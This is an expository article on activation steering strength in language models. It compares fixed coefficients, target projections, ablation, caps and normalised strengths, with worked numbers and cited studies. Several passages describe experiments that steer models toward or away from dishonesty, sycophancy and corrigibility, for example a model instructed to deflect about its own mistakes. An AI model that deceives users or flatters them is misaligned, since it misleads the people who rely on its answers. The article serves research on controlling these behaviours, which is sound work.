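# Fixed and input-dependent strength in activation steering

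## What steering strength is and how a fixed amount can overshoot

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by editing the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. To get more cheerful answers, for example, someone finds a pattern in those numbers that goes with cheerful text and adds some of it each time the model produces a word, or subtracts it to get less cheerful answers. The amount added or subtracted is the steering strength. Most methods use the same strength for every input. Others calculate it from the input, on the reasoning that a text that is already cheerful needs a smaller push than a gloomy one. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

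The technique took its present form in 2023, when Alexander Turner and colleagues published Activation Addition. They subtracted a model's internal state on one prompt from its state on a contrasting prompt, and added the difference at the start of new texts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, noted that this worked for only some behaviours and prompts, and averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs instead. The field then grew quickly, and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 papers, most of them less than a year old. Nearly all of this work was about which pattern to add. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gave the first theoretical treatment of how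 much to add.

### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, called the activation and written h. The layer computes an update from the activations of the current token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the current token's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so an edit a third of the way up passes through more than 50 others before it can change a word.

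A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one axis per number. Most work on steering assumes that a property of text, such as a tone, a topic or a readiness to lie, corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving the point along the direction gives more of the property. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Write v for a vector of length 1 that points in such a direction. The projection of an activation onto it is

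p = v·h,

which means: multiply each entry of v by the matching entry of h, and add up the products. The result is a single number that tells how far along the direction the activation lies, and people read it as how strongly the activation expresses the feature. That reading is an assumption. As Wehner and colleagues put it, such a vector has an intended relationship to the way the model really represents a concept, and the intention can fail.

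The commonest way to find v is to subtract one average from another. Collect texts that show the feature and texts that do not, run the model on both sets, and record the activations at one layer. Call the mean activation of the texts with the feature μ₊ and the mean of the others μ₋. Then

d = μ₊ − μ₋ and v = d / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels in the subtraction. Whatever differs between them stays, wanted or not, so researchers take trouble to match the sets. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the two versions were identical except for the answer letter at the end. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made some mistake and a user asks about it, and gave the model instructions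 that differed only in a closing line, which told it either to report truthfully or to deflect. They found their direction by training a classifier to tell honest from dishonest activations. On Llama-3.3-70B this gave nearly the same direction as subtracting the means (an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 is identical); on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the match for honesty was looser, at 0.80.

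The mean projection onto v is ‖d‖ higher for texts with the feature than for the other texts, because v·μ₊ − v·μ₋ = v·d = ‖d‖. The length of the difference of means is therefore also the gap between the two groups' means along v.

### The fixed rule

Fixed steering replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α, the coefficient, is the same number for every input and every steered token. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The effect on the projection follows in one line:

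p′ = v·(h + αv) = p + α(v·v) = p + α,

because v has length 1. Everything in h that is perpendicular to v stays where it was. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, write the rule in this form, and remark that it shifts every token by the same amount whatever the activation already contains.

A value of α can be interpreted only if its units are known, and papers use different units. Herbster and colleagues scale their steering vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by exactly the gap between the two group means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, multiply a chosen factor by the largest value that the feature reaches on their evaluation data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that activation lengths differ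 greatly between layers and between model families, so the same raw α could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. It therefore uses h′ = h + α‖h‖v, with α between 0 and 1. The size of this edit varies from token to token with ‖h‖ but does not depend on p, so two activations of equal length get the same edit even if one is full of the feature and the other has none.

### Three inputs and one constant

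Some invented numbers show what the rule does. Suppose that neutral text has a mean projection of 2. Text with the feature has a mean of 8 and usually falls between 6 and 10. The difference of means is then 6 units long. Three inputs arrive, A, B and C, with projections of 1, 5 and 9. A has none of the feature, B has some, and C already has as much as a typical text that shows it. (A real input has many tokens, each with its own projection. One number per input keeps the arithmetic short, but A, B and C could as well be three words in one sentence.)

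| Input | Projection before steering | After adding 6 | After subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 11 | −1 |
| C | 9 | 15 | 3 |

Adding 6 works for A, which ends at 7, inside the usual range. B and C both overshoot. B ends at 11, just above the range. C needed no steering and ends at 15, as far above the mean for text with the feature as A started below it.

Subtracting a fixed amount can overshoot in the other direction. If the aim is to remove the feature, the projection should end up near 2. C, which had the feature, ends at 3, but B falls to −1, and A, which had nothing to remove, falls to −5, well outside the range that neutral text produces. A projection of −5 has no obvious meaning. It may represent the opposite mood if the feature is a mood, but a topic such as bridges has no opposite, so the edit only moves the activation to an unusual value.

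No fixed α puts all three inputs between 6 and 10. It must be at least 5 to bring A into that range and at most 1 to keep C there. Setting α to exactly 5 puts A and B on the edges of the range, at 6 and 10, but leaves C at 14. Addition moves every input by the same amount, so A and C stay 8 apart, and the range is only 4 wide.

Adding 6 is still a reasonable choice, because it moves the average neutral text from 2 to 8, the average for text with the feature. If every input were close to 2, the same constant would work for all of them. The error for each input equals its distance from the neutral average, so the size of the errors depends on how widely real inputs spread, which differs by feature. In the projections that Herbster and colleagues plotted, compassionate and dismissive responses hardly overlapped, while honest and dishonest ones partly did.

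### Two kinds of "too much"

C at 15 has too much of the feature in the sense that its projection exceeds the intended value, which can be checked without reading the output. People also call steering too strong when the text becomes repetitive or ungrammatical, or stops answering the question. Panickssery and colleagues encountered this problem early on and restricted their range of multipliers because larger ones made open-ended answers worse, according to both human readers and GPT-4.

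It is tempting to treat these as one problem, since a projection of 15 is something the later layers rarely met in training. The theory keeps them apart. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the effect of strength as a gain, which grows with the projection, and a separate "validity decay", which sets in as the edit carries an activation away from the region where ordinary activations lie. For a positive strength m the decay factor is

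D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−k),

where m₊ is the distance along the steering line to a point inside the ordinary region, and L and k control how fast validity drops beyond it. When L is large, a big excess costs little. Nothing in the formula ties m₊ or L to the feature's own mean or range, so the decay need not begin where the overshoot begins.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues reach a related result by analysing a simplified model in which each concept is a set of words. As α grows, the probability of the target concept follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, follows a U centred on zero and rises with the square of α when α is small. Even a small α therefore makes prediction very slightly worse, long before any feature has overshot. When α is very large, the output of a real transformer stops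 depending on the prompt, and v alone determines which tokens the model favours. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same curves, with some exceptions to the S-curve. They describe a "sweet spot" at intermediate α, where words related to the concept have become likely but the model has not yet concentrated its predictions on a handful of them. Its position shifts with the context, which they take as a reason to choose α separately for each prompt.

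Large overshoots can also do only modest damage to the text. Herbster and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest and then steered it toward honesty. Their best fixed setting added four times the gap between the group means. On the scale of the worked example that is +24, enough to move neutral text from 2 to 26. A judge rated the coherence of the results at 89 out of 100, against 95 for the unsteered model with honest instructions. Another of their methods reset only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side, moving them to a target 36 standard deviations above the honest mean, and coherence was 87. (The standard deviation is that of averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do, so the figure of 36 overstates how extreme the target is for a single token.) The two methods scored 75 and 77 for honesty, while honest instructions without steering scored 93,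 so an overshoot in the projection p does not guarantee too much of the feature in the text.

*MoRFI* (2026) reports a similar case, with weaker evidence. It used steering to recover knowledge in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the best edits were about two to four times as long as the displacement they were meant to undo. Recovery did not seem to suffer, but *MoRFI* did not directly measure the effect of the overshoot, and recalling facts is a different task from writing well.

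The direction of an edit, as well as its size, can break the text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares edits that changed the length and angle of the activations by nearly the same amount. Suppressing one combination of features produced meaningless placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matching size. A rule based only on the size of the edit would have missed this difference.

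### How researchers score steered text

A strong edit can produce the intended feature but ruin the writing, so a score has to cover both. The scheme in AxBench is now common. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had the steered model answer ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 strengths. Another language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporated the feature (the concept score), whether it addressed the instruction (the instruct score) and how well it read (the fluency score). They used half of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other half to report results, so that a strength that scored well by chance on the first half would not inflate the final figure.

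They combined the marks with a harmonic mean. With C, I and F for the three scores,

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

and the overall score is zero if any of the three is zero. Suppose an answer drips with the feature and stays on the subject, but is not fluent: 2, 2 and 0. An ordinary average gives it 1.33, which beats an answer that gets 1 on everything. The harmonic mean gives the garbled answer 0 and the middling answer 1. It is just as hard on steering that does nothing, since a fluent, relevant answer without the feature also scores 0.

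This measure can miss overshoot, which matters for the dispute over strength. The concept score stops at 2, for clear expression, and has no penalty for excess. If input C goes to 15 and the answer is still readable and relevant, it gets full marks. A benchmark of this kind detects overshoot only when it lowers relevance or fluency. Some loss is usual. When Wu and colleagues raised the strength, the instruct score fell for every method they tried.

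Other groups score the trait and coherence separately. Herbster and colleagues had one judge rate the trait and another rate coherence, both out of 100, then chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the unsteered model's coherence. By that rule, a coherence score of 87 passes if the unsteered model scored 95. A stricter rule might well have led to a smaller strength, so when two papers disagree about the best strength, part of the disagreement may come from different limits on how much coherence could be lost.

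Capability tests check for harm that a reader of the text could miss. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, MATH has mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran these and other tests on 23 steering methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026). They defined a side effect as the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts, and found that side effects generally grew with strength. But good test results don't guarantee good prose. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B the coherence of steered text collapsed in ways that declines in knowledge and fluency did not predict.

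### Four views on choosing the amount

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) say that a fixed coefficient systematically under-steers or over-steers. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) objects that a constant vector ignores how much activations differ between inputs and may distort directions the model needs. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) concludes that the push should be smaller for activations that already point the right way. Directional ablation, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) presents alongside fixed addition, is a simple and long-standing precedent for adjusting the change to each activation. It subtracts pv from the activation, which removes exactly as much of the direction v as was there.

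Researchers have responded in four ways. Some keep a single constant, tune it carefully, and accept that a few inputs will get more steering than they need. Others move the projection to a chosen value, or change it only when it crosses a cap or a floor, so the size of the edit depends on where the projection started. A third group multiplies the edit by a gate, a number usually between 0 and 1 that rises when a detector finds that the input needs steering. A fourth uses an algorithm that learns the coefficient from examples or corrects it by feedback while the model is running.

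## The case for one fixed strength

A fixed coefficient avoids the errors that can arise when the strength is adjusted to each input. The adjustment relies on, for example, a measured projection, a classifier or a second run of the model, and any of these can be wrong. If a detector used in steering toward cheerfulness mistakes a gloomy text for a cheerful one, the text isn't steered, whereas a constant would have steered it anyway. A constant is also easy to inspect, because an auditor has only one vector and one number to look at. Someone can prefer a constant for these reasons and still accept the standard objection that it ignores how much of the feature an input already has, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the method's major limitations.

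A fixed strength also adds almost no computation. Adding the same vector to every token at one layer is equivalent to adding a bias term to that layer, so a developer can write the edit into the weights and distribute the model with no steering code, whereas a gate or a feedback loop has to run alongside the model.

Addition also keeps inputs distinct. In the worked example, A, B and C are still 4 apart after steering, so later layers can still use the difference. Resetting all three to 8 would erase it. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Representation Surgery* that a model whose activations no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text might even write more toxic text.

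Some of the harm that people blame on the strength may come from the direction. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* cleans the steering vector by removing variation, such as topic or writing style, that the target texts share with other texts. It does not make the strength depend on the feature, yet with the same grid of strengths for every method, the cleaned vector scored 75 to 151 per cent higher on AxBench than the ordinary difference of means. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 2.

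### Tuning the constant once

Panickssery and colleagues set the usual procedure with contrastive activation addition (CAA). They worked with seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and corrigibility (accepting correction). They added each behaviour's steering vector to Llama 2 Chat one layer at a time, with multipliers of −1 and +1, and measured the change on 50 multiple-choice questions not used to build the vector. The best layer was 13 or one near it in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They then tried a range of multipliers at the best layer and had GPT-4 rate written answers from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

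The results varied by behaviour. In the larger model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.45 with a multiplier of −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 with +1. For sycophancy, the same three figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it. Steering mostly preserved general knowledge: the average probability of a correct MMLU answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Panickssery and colleagues also point out that choosing the layer first, with a single multiplier, favours whichever layer suits that multiplier.

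Some theory supports sweeping α to find a best value. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the probability of most words rises with α to a peak and then falls. Words outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than words inside it. Sweeping α is a way to find the range where the unwanted words are becoming less likely while the wanted ones are still becoming more likely.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether a constant works on questions beyond those used to choose it, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and the same seven behaviours. Raj chose a layer for each behaviour, then picked the coefficient between −2 and 2 that changed the behaviour most while keeping capability loss within a limit. The limit was a drop of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), judged by the pessimistic end of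 a 95 per cent confidence interval. Raj then ran new questions with the layer and coefficient fixed.

The change in behaviour carried over almost perfectly. Across 109 frozen settings, the average probability of the intended answer rose by 0.125 on the questions used for tuning and 0.124 on the new ones, and the ranking of the settings hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.945). Random vectors of the same length produced almost no gain. Capability was harder to protect:

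- With a limit of 1 point, the search picked a coefficient of zero in 32 of 56 cases. Of the 24 settings that did steer, 9 passed both the behaviour and the capability test on new questions.
- With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed both.
- With a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

Raj notes that the poor result at 1 point may partly reflect noise, because a confidence interval can easily be wider than that.

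This is good evidence that a constant tuned once will keep working on new inputs that resemble the old ones, but weaker evidence about other uses. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in tuning, fell by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. For sycophancy, written answers followed the multiple-choice results. A judge's mean score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, written answers did not follow the multiple-choice results, and the score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The gains are also averages over questions, and an average can stay the same even when the effect on individual questions varies widely.

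### The least-squares argument for a translation

Singh and colleagues supplied the best theoretical argument for a constant. Take a source group of activations, such as those of neutral texts, and a target group, such as those of texts with the feature. Allow any affine edit s, which multiplies an activation by a matrix W and adds a vector b, and apply it to the source group only. Among the edits that bring the source group's mean to the target group's mean, look for the one that changes the activations least:

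minimise E‖s(h) − h‖² subject to E[s(h)] = μ₊,

where E is the average over the source group. The solution is to set W to the identity matrix, which leaves h as it was, and b to the difference of the means:

s(h) = h + μ₊ − μ₋ = h + d.

This is fixed steering with α = ‖d‖, which adds the same vector to every activation in the group. It is the only solution when the source group varies in every dimension.

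Singh and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument shows why it is true. Write δ for the change that an edit makes to one activation. Matching the means forces the average of δ to equal d, and for any random vector

E‖δ‖² = ‖E[δ]‖² + E‖δ − E[δ]‖² = ‖d‖² + E‖δ − d‖².

Nothing can reduce the first term. The second is zero only if every activation gets the same change, so any variation in strength between inputs makes this measure larger than it needs to be.

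The measure, however, depends only on how far activations move and where their average ends up. Suppose A, B and C are the whole source group. Their mean projection is 5 and the target mean is 8, so the optimal translation adds 3. The table compares this translation with two other edits.

| Edit | A | B | C | Mean | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to each | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 27 |
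| Move each to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 59 |
| Raise to 6 if below 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 26 |

The translation hits the target mean exactly, but it leaves A below the usual range of 6 to 10 and C above it. Moving each input to 8 puts all three on target but changes the activations more than twice as much. Raising only the inputs below 6 puts all three inside the range and changes the activations slightly less than the translation does. It fails the test only because its mean is 7 instead of 8. The theorem is correct, but few people steering a model care about the mean projection for its own sake.

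The theorem also assumes a way to tell which group an input belongs to, because the edit applies to the source group and leaves the target group alone. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network for this, which identified the gender of the person in a biography with 96.8 per cent accuracy. To reduce toxic text, they edited an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. With the original groups of the worked example, whose means are 2 and 8, the threshold under this rule is 5. A gets the full push of 6 units and ends at 7, while C stays at 9. B is exactly at the threshold, so it either moves to 11 or stays at 5, just outside the range in both cases. The theorem therefore supports giving the same push to every input that needs one, but it doesn't support steering every input, which would also push C.

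A translation also does not change the spread of the source group, so Singh and colleagues derived a second edit that matches the two groups' covariances as well as their means. The size of this edit varies from input to input. In GPT-2 Large, the translation cut the share of toxic completions from 25 to 16 per cent, and the second edit cut it to 9. Both edits made the text less natural. Perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the translation and to 30.7 with the second edit. Neither edit had a coefficient to tune, so a larger translation might have matched the second edit on both measures.

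### Strength as a fraction of the activation's length

Many papers, including *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, state the strength as a fraction of the activation's length, also called its norm, because lengths differ between layers and models. If c is the fraction, the edit is c‖h‖v. A value of 1 is very large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered emotion in a model that reads both images and text, reports activations between 244 and 391 units long in the layers it used, and differences between group means of 33 to 59 units. Setting c to 1 would have moved an activation about seven times as far as the gap between the groups, which corresponds to a c of roughly 0.14. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered models from one language to another, found that many effective settings made fairly small relative changes, and that unstable text was more common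 with large ones.

The unit of steering strength affects scientific conclusions as well as convenience. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) built directions for concepts such as Paris and measured how much steering raised the probability of words about Paris over words about Tokyo. Their main test used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With an unscaled vector, one raw coefficient, a fixed layer and a simple measure of the target word's probability, models appeared steadily easier to steer as their size increased. But the same raw coefficient produced edits of different relative sizes across the models. The steering vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the activation's, with no consistent relation to model size.

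They then scaled each edit to the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on some concepts before scoring the rest. Steering worked at every size, and the trend was no longer statistically significant. The estimated slope was +0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate increase with size remains possible. Correcting any one of the units, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength was enough to remove the significant trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen add that raw coefficients could also produce a false decline. They cite *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which applied CAA to models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, as finding that steering becomes less effective as models grow.

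Stating the strength as a fraction does not remove the need for tuning. When Wu, Zhao and Chen used the same layer (two thirds of the way up) and the same fraction (c = 1) in every model, the share of concepts that passed their tests varied between 25 and 88 per cent from one model size to the next. When they chose the layer and strength for each model, the share stayed between 71 and 100 per cent. As c increased, the effect rose, peaked at a low or intermediate value and then declined. Longer activations also do not always tolerate longer edits. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations in a 2-billion-parameter model were about 188 units long at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22. The same coefficients therefore produced edits about 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the text there became incoherent. Layer 24 is also close to the output, so few layers remain to absorb an edit.

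Researchers disagree about which unit to use for which comparison. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses raw α to compare layers of one model and the relative measure to compare models, whereas Raj argues that raw α is not comparable even between layers. They also disagree about which length to use. Raj divides by the average length at a layer, so every token there gets the same constant, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses each token's own length.

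Scaling the push by the length of each token's activation adapts it to the activation's size, not to the feature. Suppose A, B and C have activations 40, 60 and 80 units long, and c is 0.1. They get pushes of 4, 6 and 8 and end at 5, 11 and 17, so C gets the largest push although it needed none. If the lengths were reversed, the inputs would end at 9, 11 and 13, but this better result would be due to luck.

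### Steering one token and then stopping

A fixed strength need not last for the whole answer. Panickssery and colleagues suggested in 2023 that steering fewer tokens might give more effect for less damage, and Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested the idea in detail. Their method, Prefix Steering, begins at the last token of the prompt, applies a constant coefficient to the first k tokens from there, and then stops:

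cₜ = c₀ for t < k, and cₜ = 0 afterwards,

where t counts tokens from the end of the prompt. They concentrated on k = 1 and k = 5. With k = 1 the model writes its entire answer without further steering. In one example, the edit to the last prompt token led the model to begin its reply to a request for drug-synthesis instructions with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse unaided.

The idea came from a comparison with prompting, which also acts only at the start. At each layer, a component called an attention head gives the current token a weighted average of vectors from the tokens before it. An extra word in the prompt adds one more vector to that average. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild algebraic condition, editing an existing token can have exactly the same effect. The edit raises that token's weight to the sum of the two original weights and replaces its vector with the weighted mean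 of the two original vectors. The proof covers one head at one layer with everything else held fixed, and the required edit depends on the prompt and the context. It explains why a brief edit might act like a prompt, but does not show that the two are equivalent in a whole model. In their experiments, Zhu and Zhu used the ordinary difference of means instead, which pointed partly in the same direction as the required edit.

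They also worked out how much harder one push must be to stand in for several. To imitate a push of λ on a set of tokens S by pushing only token j, the coefficient should be about

β = λ · (Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ,

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i. If five tokens get equal attention, one push of 30 replaces five of 6. For input C that would mean a projection of 39 on a single token and ordinary values afterwards. Prefix Steering can therefore make the overshoot much larger while it lasts. It limits the number of tokens that overshoot, which is a different remedy from giving C a smaller push. Zhu and Zhu found that this formula gave the closest match to the attention outputs among the strengths they tried, but they did not use it to set the strength, because matching full-length steering could also reproduce its damage.

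They chose the strength by tuning. The experiments covered four models (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion) and five tasks:

- refusing harmful requests
- writing with positive sentiment
- writing politely
- ending a mathematical solution with the answer in a box
- ending it with the answer in plain text

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and with accuracy on 400 mathematics problems for the other two. They tried nine layers and strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length. They used 50 tuning examples to pick the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered capability score. Short and full-length steering used the same layer. They repeated the tests with COAST, which rotates an activation to a chosen angle from the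 steering vector. The size of that edit depends on the activation, so only the experiments with plain addition are direct evidence about fixed strength.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full-length steering gave and preserved more capability, though full-length steering sometimes gave stronger control. As Zhu and Zhu steered more tokens in OLMo 3 7B, the model became somewhat safer but lost more accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The formatting results are the most striking, because an edit at the beginning still influenced how the model wrote its final answer after reasoning at length. Ordinary instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box their mathematical answers, which makes an instruction not to do so less effective.

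For OLMo 3 7B they also compared short prefixes with other ways of setting the strength over time. One was a constant for the whole answer. Two reduced the strength on a fixed schedule:

linear decay: cₜ = c₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0)

exponential decay: cₜ = c₀ · exp(−t/128),

where K is the token at which linear decay reaches zero. The last two were adjustable rules: Dynamic Activation Composition, which the paper calls DAS and which sets the strength from how much steering would change the next word's probabilities, and Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), which pushes harder when a detector finds less of the concept. Steering one token generally preserved the most capability, and steering five gave more control for some loss of it. Full-length steering and the other policies achieved higher control than the short prefixes in several settings. None of them consistently improved on the short prefixes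 in both control and capability.

Those results make a short fixed push a strong competitor, but the comparison was less fair to some methods than to others. Each strength in the search grid was ten times the previous one. If full-length steering works best at 0.3 times the activation length, the nearest strengths tested were 0.1 and 1, and an error of that size matters more when it affects every token. The two adjustable rules kept the settings from their original papers, a maximum strength of 2 for DAS and a scale of 12 for ACT, which were chosen for other models. Given Wu, Zhao and Chen's results, there is little reason to expect those settings to suit OLMo 3. Zhu and Zhu also scored control by whether a judge found the intended behaviour. Unintelligible answers counted as failures, but nobody rated how well the remaining text read, so the tests measure capability better than fluency.

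## The case for moving a feature to a set value or range

A fixed coefficient determines how far each activation moves, so where it ends up depends on where it started. The alternative is to choose the end point. Someone who wants cheerful text picks a target projection onto the steering direction, such as 8, measures each activation's current projection, and adds the difference along that direction. If the text is already exuberant, the difference may be negative, so the edit lowers the projection slightly.

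Call the target t. The edit has to change the projection by t − p, and the shortest vector that does so points along v, because anything perpendicular to v would lengthen the edit without affecting the projection. The rule is therefore

h′ = h + (t − p)v,

and the new projection is v·h′ = p + (t − p) = t, whatever p was. With a target of 8, the worked example gives:

| Input | Projection before | Edit | Projection after |
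|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +7 | 8 |
| B | 5 | +3 | 8 |
| C | 9 | −1 | 8 |

All three end up in the usual range of 6 to 10, which no constant could achieve. The rule requires one extra dot product per token, and even that can be avoided. The rule multiplies h by a fixed matrix, I − vvᵀ, and adds a fixed vector, tv. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can build affine edits like this one into a model's weights, just as with a constant.

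A target is also easier to interpret than a coefficient because it is a position on the same scale as the data. In principle, someone could choose a target from a histogram of projections, but people still search for one in practice. The honesty target that worked best for Herbster and colleagues was far above the honest mean.

### Removing the projection, and why zero may not be neutral

Setting the target value t to 0 gives directional ablation, h′ = h − pv, where p is the component of the activation h along the unit vector v. If p is 1, 5 and 9 for inputs A, B and C, the edits are −1, −5 and −9, and p becomes 0 for all three.

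Setting the projection to 0 removes the component along the feature direction, but it leaves all three inputs 2 units below neutral, because neutral text in the example has a mean projection of 2. A started only 1 unit below neutral, so it moves further away. The origin of the activation space need not be neutral, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* gives two reasons not to treat it as a default: models usually show most behaviours to some degree, so "absent" is not the normal state, and ordinary activations tend to lie far from zero.

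Gaintseva and colleagues count a concept as removed when a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess at whether it was present, and they look for the affine edit that achieves this while changing the activations least. They found that plain removal is the best edit when the activations have a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variance in every direction. If only the mean condition fails, the best edit sets the projection to its average over all texts, which would be 5 in the worked example if half of the texts have the feature. If the activations are also correlated, the best edit generally no longer points along v.

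Moving every projection to 5 disturbs the activations least, while moving them all to 2 makes every text resemble neutral text along v. For removing cheerfulness, 2 is probably the better choice.

An edit that depends on p can still damage inputs that need no change. For example, doubling the removal gives a reflection, h′ = h − 2pv, which turns a projection of p into −p. People use it to replace one concept with another, but it also replaces the second with the first. Gaintseva and colleagues used it on SDXL, an image generator, to turn horses into motorcycles, and scored how well each image matched a description of a motorcycle. The score rose from 49.1 to 69.5 for prompts about horses, but fell from 70.7 to 52.9 for prompts that already asked for a motorcycle. Their method, MidSteer, fits an affine map that works in only one direction. It scored 68.7 on the horse prompts and left the motorcycle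 prompts at 70.7.

### Affine concept editing and the reference point

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* corrects plain removal by measuring from neutral text instead of from the origin. The method is called affine concept editing. Write m₋ = v·μ₋ for the mean projection of texts without the feature. The edit is

h′ = h + (m₋ + a‖d‖ − p)v,

where a is the setting that the user chooses. Since ‖d‖ is the gap between the two group means, a = 0 moves every activation to the mean of neutral text and a = 1 moves it to the mean of text with the feature. In the worked example the target is 2 + 6a, so a = 0.5 means 5. A coefficient of 0 in ordinary addition leaves the activations alone, whereas a = 0 here brings every input to neutral.

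The best evidence that the reference point matters comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which processes text by updating a running summary instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Plain removal reduced its output to strings of digits and fragments of words. When the reference point was added back, the model wrote coherent sentences. Both edits flatten the projection to a single value for every token and differ only in that value, so the nonsense in this model came from the wrong value and not from the flattening. Inspecting the activations also showed that plain removal was too strong an edit in this model, unlike in Llama 2. The evidence is thin because it consists of sample outputs from one unusual model, and nobody rated their coherence.

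The tests also showed that the projection does not fully determine what a model does. The method controlled behaviour more consistently than ordinary addition on the ten models tested, but it worked best at settings slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, which in the worked example would be targets a little below 2 and a little above 8. This may be because v was slightly wrong, or because some information about the feature lies outside v.

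Moving every input to the same starting value also helps with measurement. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) measured how much a model's decisions about people depend on gender or race. If an auditor adds the same vector to every loan application, an application that already reads as a man's and one that reads as neutral end up at different values, so the same coefficient means different things for the two. Cyberey and colleagues therefore moved each input to the mean projection of neutral prompts, then added each of eleven set amounts spanning the model's usual range. They fitted a line to the resulting decisions, and its slope measures how strongly the decisions depend on the concept.

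In one test, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. Changing the gender stated in the text altered its predictions by less than 1 per cent. Steering showed a difference of 5 per cent, and the model was more likely to judge men a bad risk. When the applications contained strong indirect hints of gender, the text-based measure rose towards the steering-based one, which suggests that steering had picked up a real dependence on gender.

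### Caps and floors

A target changes nearly every input, including those that were fine already. A cap changes only activations whose projection is above a maximum c, and a floor changes only those below a minimum f:

cap: h′ = h − max(p − c, 0)v

floor: h′ = h + max(f − p, 0)v

After a cap the projection is the smaller of p and c, and after a floor it is the larger of p and f.

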